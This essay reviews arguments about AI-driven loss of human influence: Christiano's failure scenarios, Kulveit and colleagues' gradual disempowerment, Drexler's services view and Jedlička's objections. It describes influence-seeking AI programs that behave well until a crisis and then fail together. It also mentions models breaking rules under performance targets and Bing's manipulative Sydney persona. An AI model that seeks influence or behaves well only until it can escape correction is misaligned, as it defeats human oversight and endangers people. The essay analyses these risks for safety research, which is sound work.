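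None of this requires an AI system that wants power, but Christiano adds a second scenario in which some systems do. Training favours programs that score well, and a program that seeks influence will score well because good work is a way to get more responsibility. Such programs might behave well until a crisis in which many of them fail at once and people can't recover. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce them. Training changes programs gradually, so it might settle on well-behaved ones before any are capable of this strategy. But he thinks the danger exists whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, so dividing the work into services wouldn't remove it.

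*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the first scenario is likely enough to worry about. According to its summary, the scenario requires the gap between easily measured goals and other goals to be much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Soviet factories and English hospitals also optimised for their measures, but governments still managed to change the targets.

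The evidence is mixed on whether a capable system will neglect everything its target leaves out. In the tests with performance targets, some language models readily broke rules but one broke none, so such neglect isn't inevitable. But those tests covered single agents in short tasks, and Christiano is describing millions of systems over many years.

Readers have complained that Christiano's essay gives few concrete details, which makes it hard to test. One possible test is to compare official figures with independent surveys. If Christiano is right, gaps like the one between English hospitals' A&E figures and patients' recollections should grow as organisations hand more work to AI systems. If such gaps shrank in many fields, his scenario would be less plausible.

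### Institutions that need people less

Better measures might fix Christiano's institutions, at least early on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that could arise even if every AI system met its local goal. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work and thinking, so they can't neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

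In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If AI systems become better at nearly all mental work, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Firms and workers will also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which will speed up the change. People might get little warning from their wages. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

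Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. This limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies will now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, accepts the general argument that culture has so far stayed within limits that keep people alive and productive, and that those limits would no longer apply if AI made human labour obsolete.

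States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes and can keep power by sharing the money with elites and the army. Profits from AI could also make other governments less dependent on taxpayers. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, which gives a ruler a reason for restraint that an automated force might not give.

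Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment a great loss, since people could no longer direct resources towards the ends they choose. Human influence would be an omitted value, like the wetland beside the aquifer, because no firm or ministry has the job of preserving it.

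People may not be able to live off their shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by Millidge that owning capital may not be enough when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Effects that pass from one institution to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state might not protect people if the economy stopped serving them, because influence between institutions can spread harm as well as correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. Firms that gain from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more workers.

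Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose automation puts most people out of work, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the government's payments, while it no longer depends on their taxes. If they also ask the government to protect them from AI-written propaganda, it gains power over what they read. If voters are given more direct control to prevent the government from abusing its power, anyone who can shape public opinion gains more control over the state.

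*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models part of this scenario as a chain of events. AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. Its proposed remedies come late in the chain and include meeting people's economic needs. Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning implies that payments to meet those needs would prevent poverty but weaken people's influence over the state.

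How serious this would be depends on how much votes and courts can achieve by themselves. Governments in many democracies work hard to please retired people, who do little paid work. This is some evidence that votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. It isn't conclusive, because pensioners have working relatives who care what happens to them, and the state still needs those relatives.

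Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures that could test their argument, including the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's role in lobbying and drafting laws. If these rose for many years while ordinary people kept their incomes and their influence over policy, the argument's central premise would be in doubt. Falling wages alone wouldn't confirm it, since people might keep their political power and use it to share the gains.

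A survey question about whether a firm uses AI can't by itself measure this kind of delegation. A firm whose clerks polish letters with a chatbot and a firm whose programs choose suppliers without human approval would both answer yes. Korinek and Balwit thought the tasks people delegated to AI in 2022 were still fairly narrow, such as ranking search results and recommending films. They noted organisations were starting to use AI where more was at stake, such as in assessing loan and job applicants.

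### Resistance and political differences

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out the conflict that disruptive technology usually provokes. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are now often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

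Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, even if such AI never appears. Similarly, a bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union's employment protections might soften the effect of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how firms deploy AI. He therefore expects countries to diverge rather than follow one path to a worldwide, permanent loss of human influence.

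Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised conflict, which is a real gap. They do consider feedback that could slow the decline, since they discuss how states restrain markets and explain why this might fail. They also expect automated surveillance and policing to stop protests before they grow. Jedlička is right that this is an assumption, but his examples don't refute it. He grants that the direct effect of early machine-breaking was often short-lived, and those workers faced human soldiers, not automated policing.

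Resistance could also lead to a worse outcome. Jedlička imagines one bloc whose jobs depend on AI, and an opposing bloc of people who have lost work or independence because of it. A conflict between them might restore human influence, or it might encourage a government to automate its police faster. His argument is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it gives no reason to expect a good outcome.

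### Competition, measures and the chance to correct mistakes

Drexler thinks competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions, while Kulveit and colleagues think it will push people out of most economic roles. Both could be right, because the boards of a thousand firms could each keep every strategic decision and still replace their staff with AI services. Labour's share of income would fall, though no board had chosen that result. As with the fishing districts, a limit would have to apply to the total across all firms, and someone would need the authority to enforce it.

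A country that sets such a limit might lose business to countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value of the activity it prevents. They therefore regard most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps that depend on international coordination. If firms in industries with strict human oversight kept their customers while less regulated rivals automated, restraint would look less damaging to business than these scenarios suggest.

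Drexler and Christiano have different tasks in mind, which is why they seem to disagree about whether stronger optimisation is dangerous. If developers judge a translation only by the text, the program can raise its score only by producing text they count as better. If they judge it by customer satisfaction, the program could also soften an insulting letter to please the reader. The campaigner's program has even more room to raise its score by influencing people, because its score depends entirely on how Bob votes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unmentioned attributes likewise applies only if the optimiser can sacrifice those attributes for a higher score. So the danger probably depends on how many tasks give systems a higher score for changing what people do or believe, and news, advertising and politics contain many such tasks.

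These writers also disagree about whether people will be able to correct the effects that separate systems have on one another. Drexler expects AI tools to help people criticise and monitor other AI systems, while Christiano expects the corrections to become too complicated for people to judge. In the robot-routing experiment, the team could fix its collisions because a program calculated the overall objective exactly for every plan. No such program exists for a society, but people can see some problems without one, such as ambulances queuing outside a hospital. Damage that builds up over decades, while every institution reports good figures, would be much harder to notice and to blame on anyone.

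Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to represent their interests at the speed of the other systems. A delegate would need to be aligned directly with its client, including on matters the client finds hard to put into words. But millions of delegates that each serve one client perfectly could still harm people outside their bargains, so someone would have to set rules for the delegates as well.
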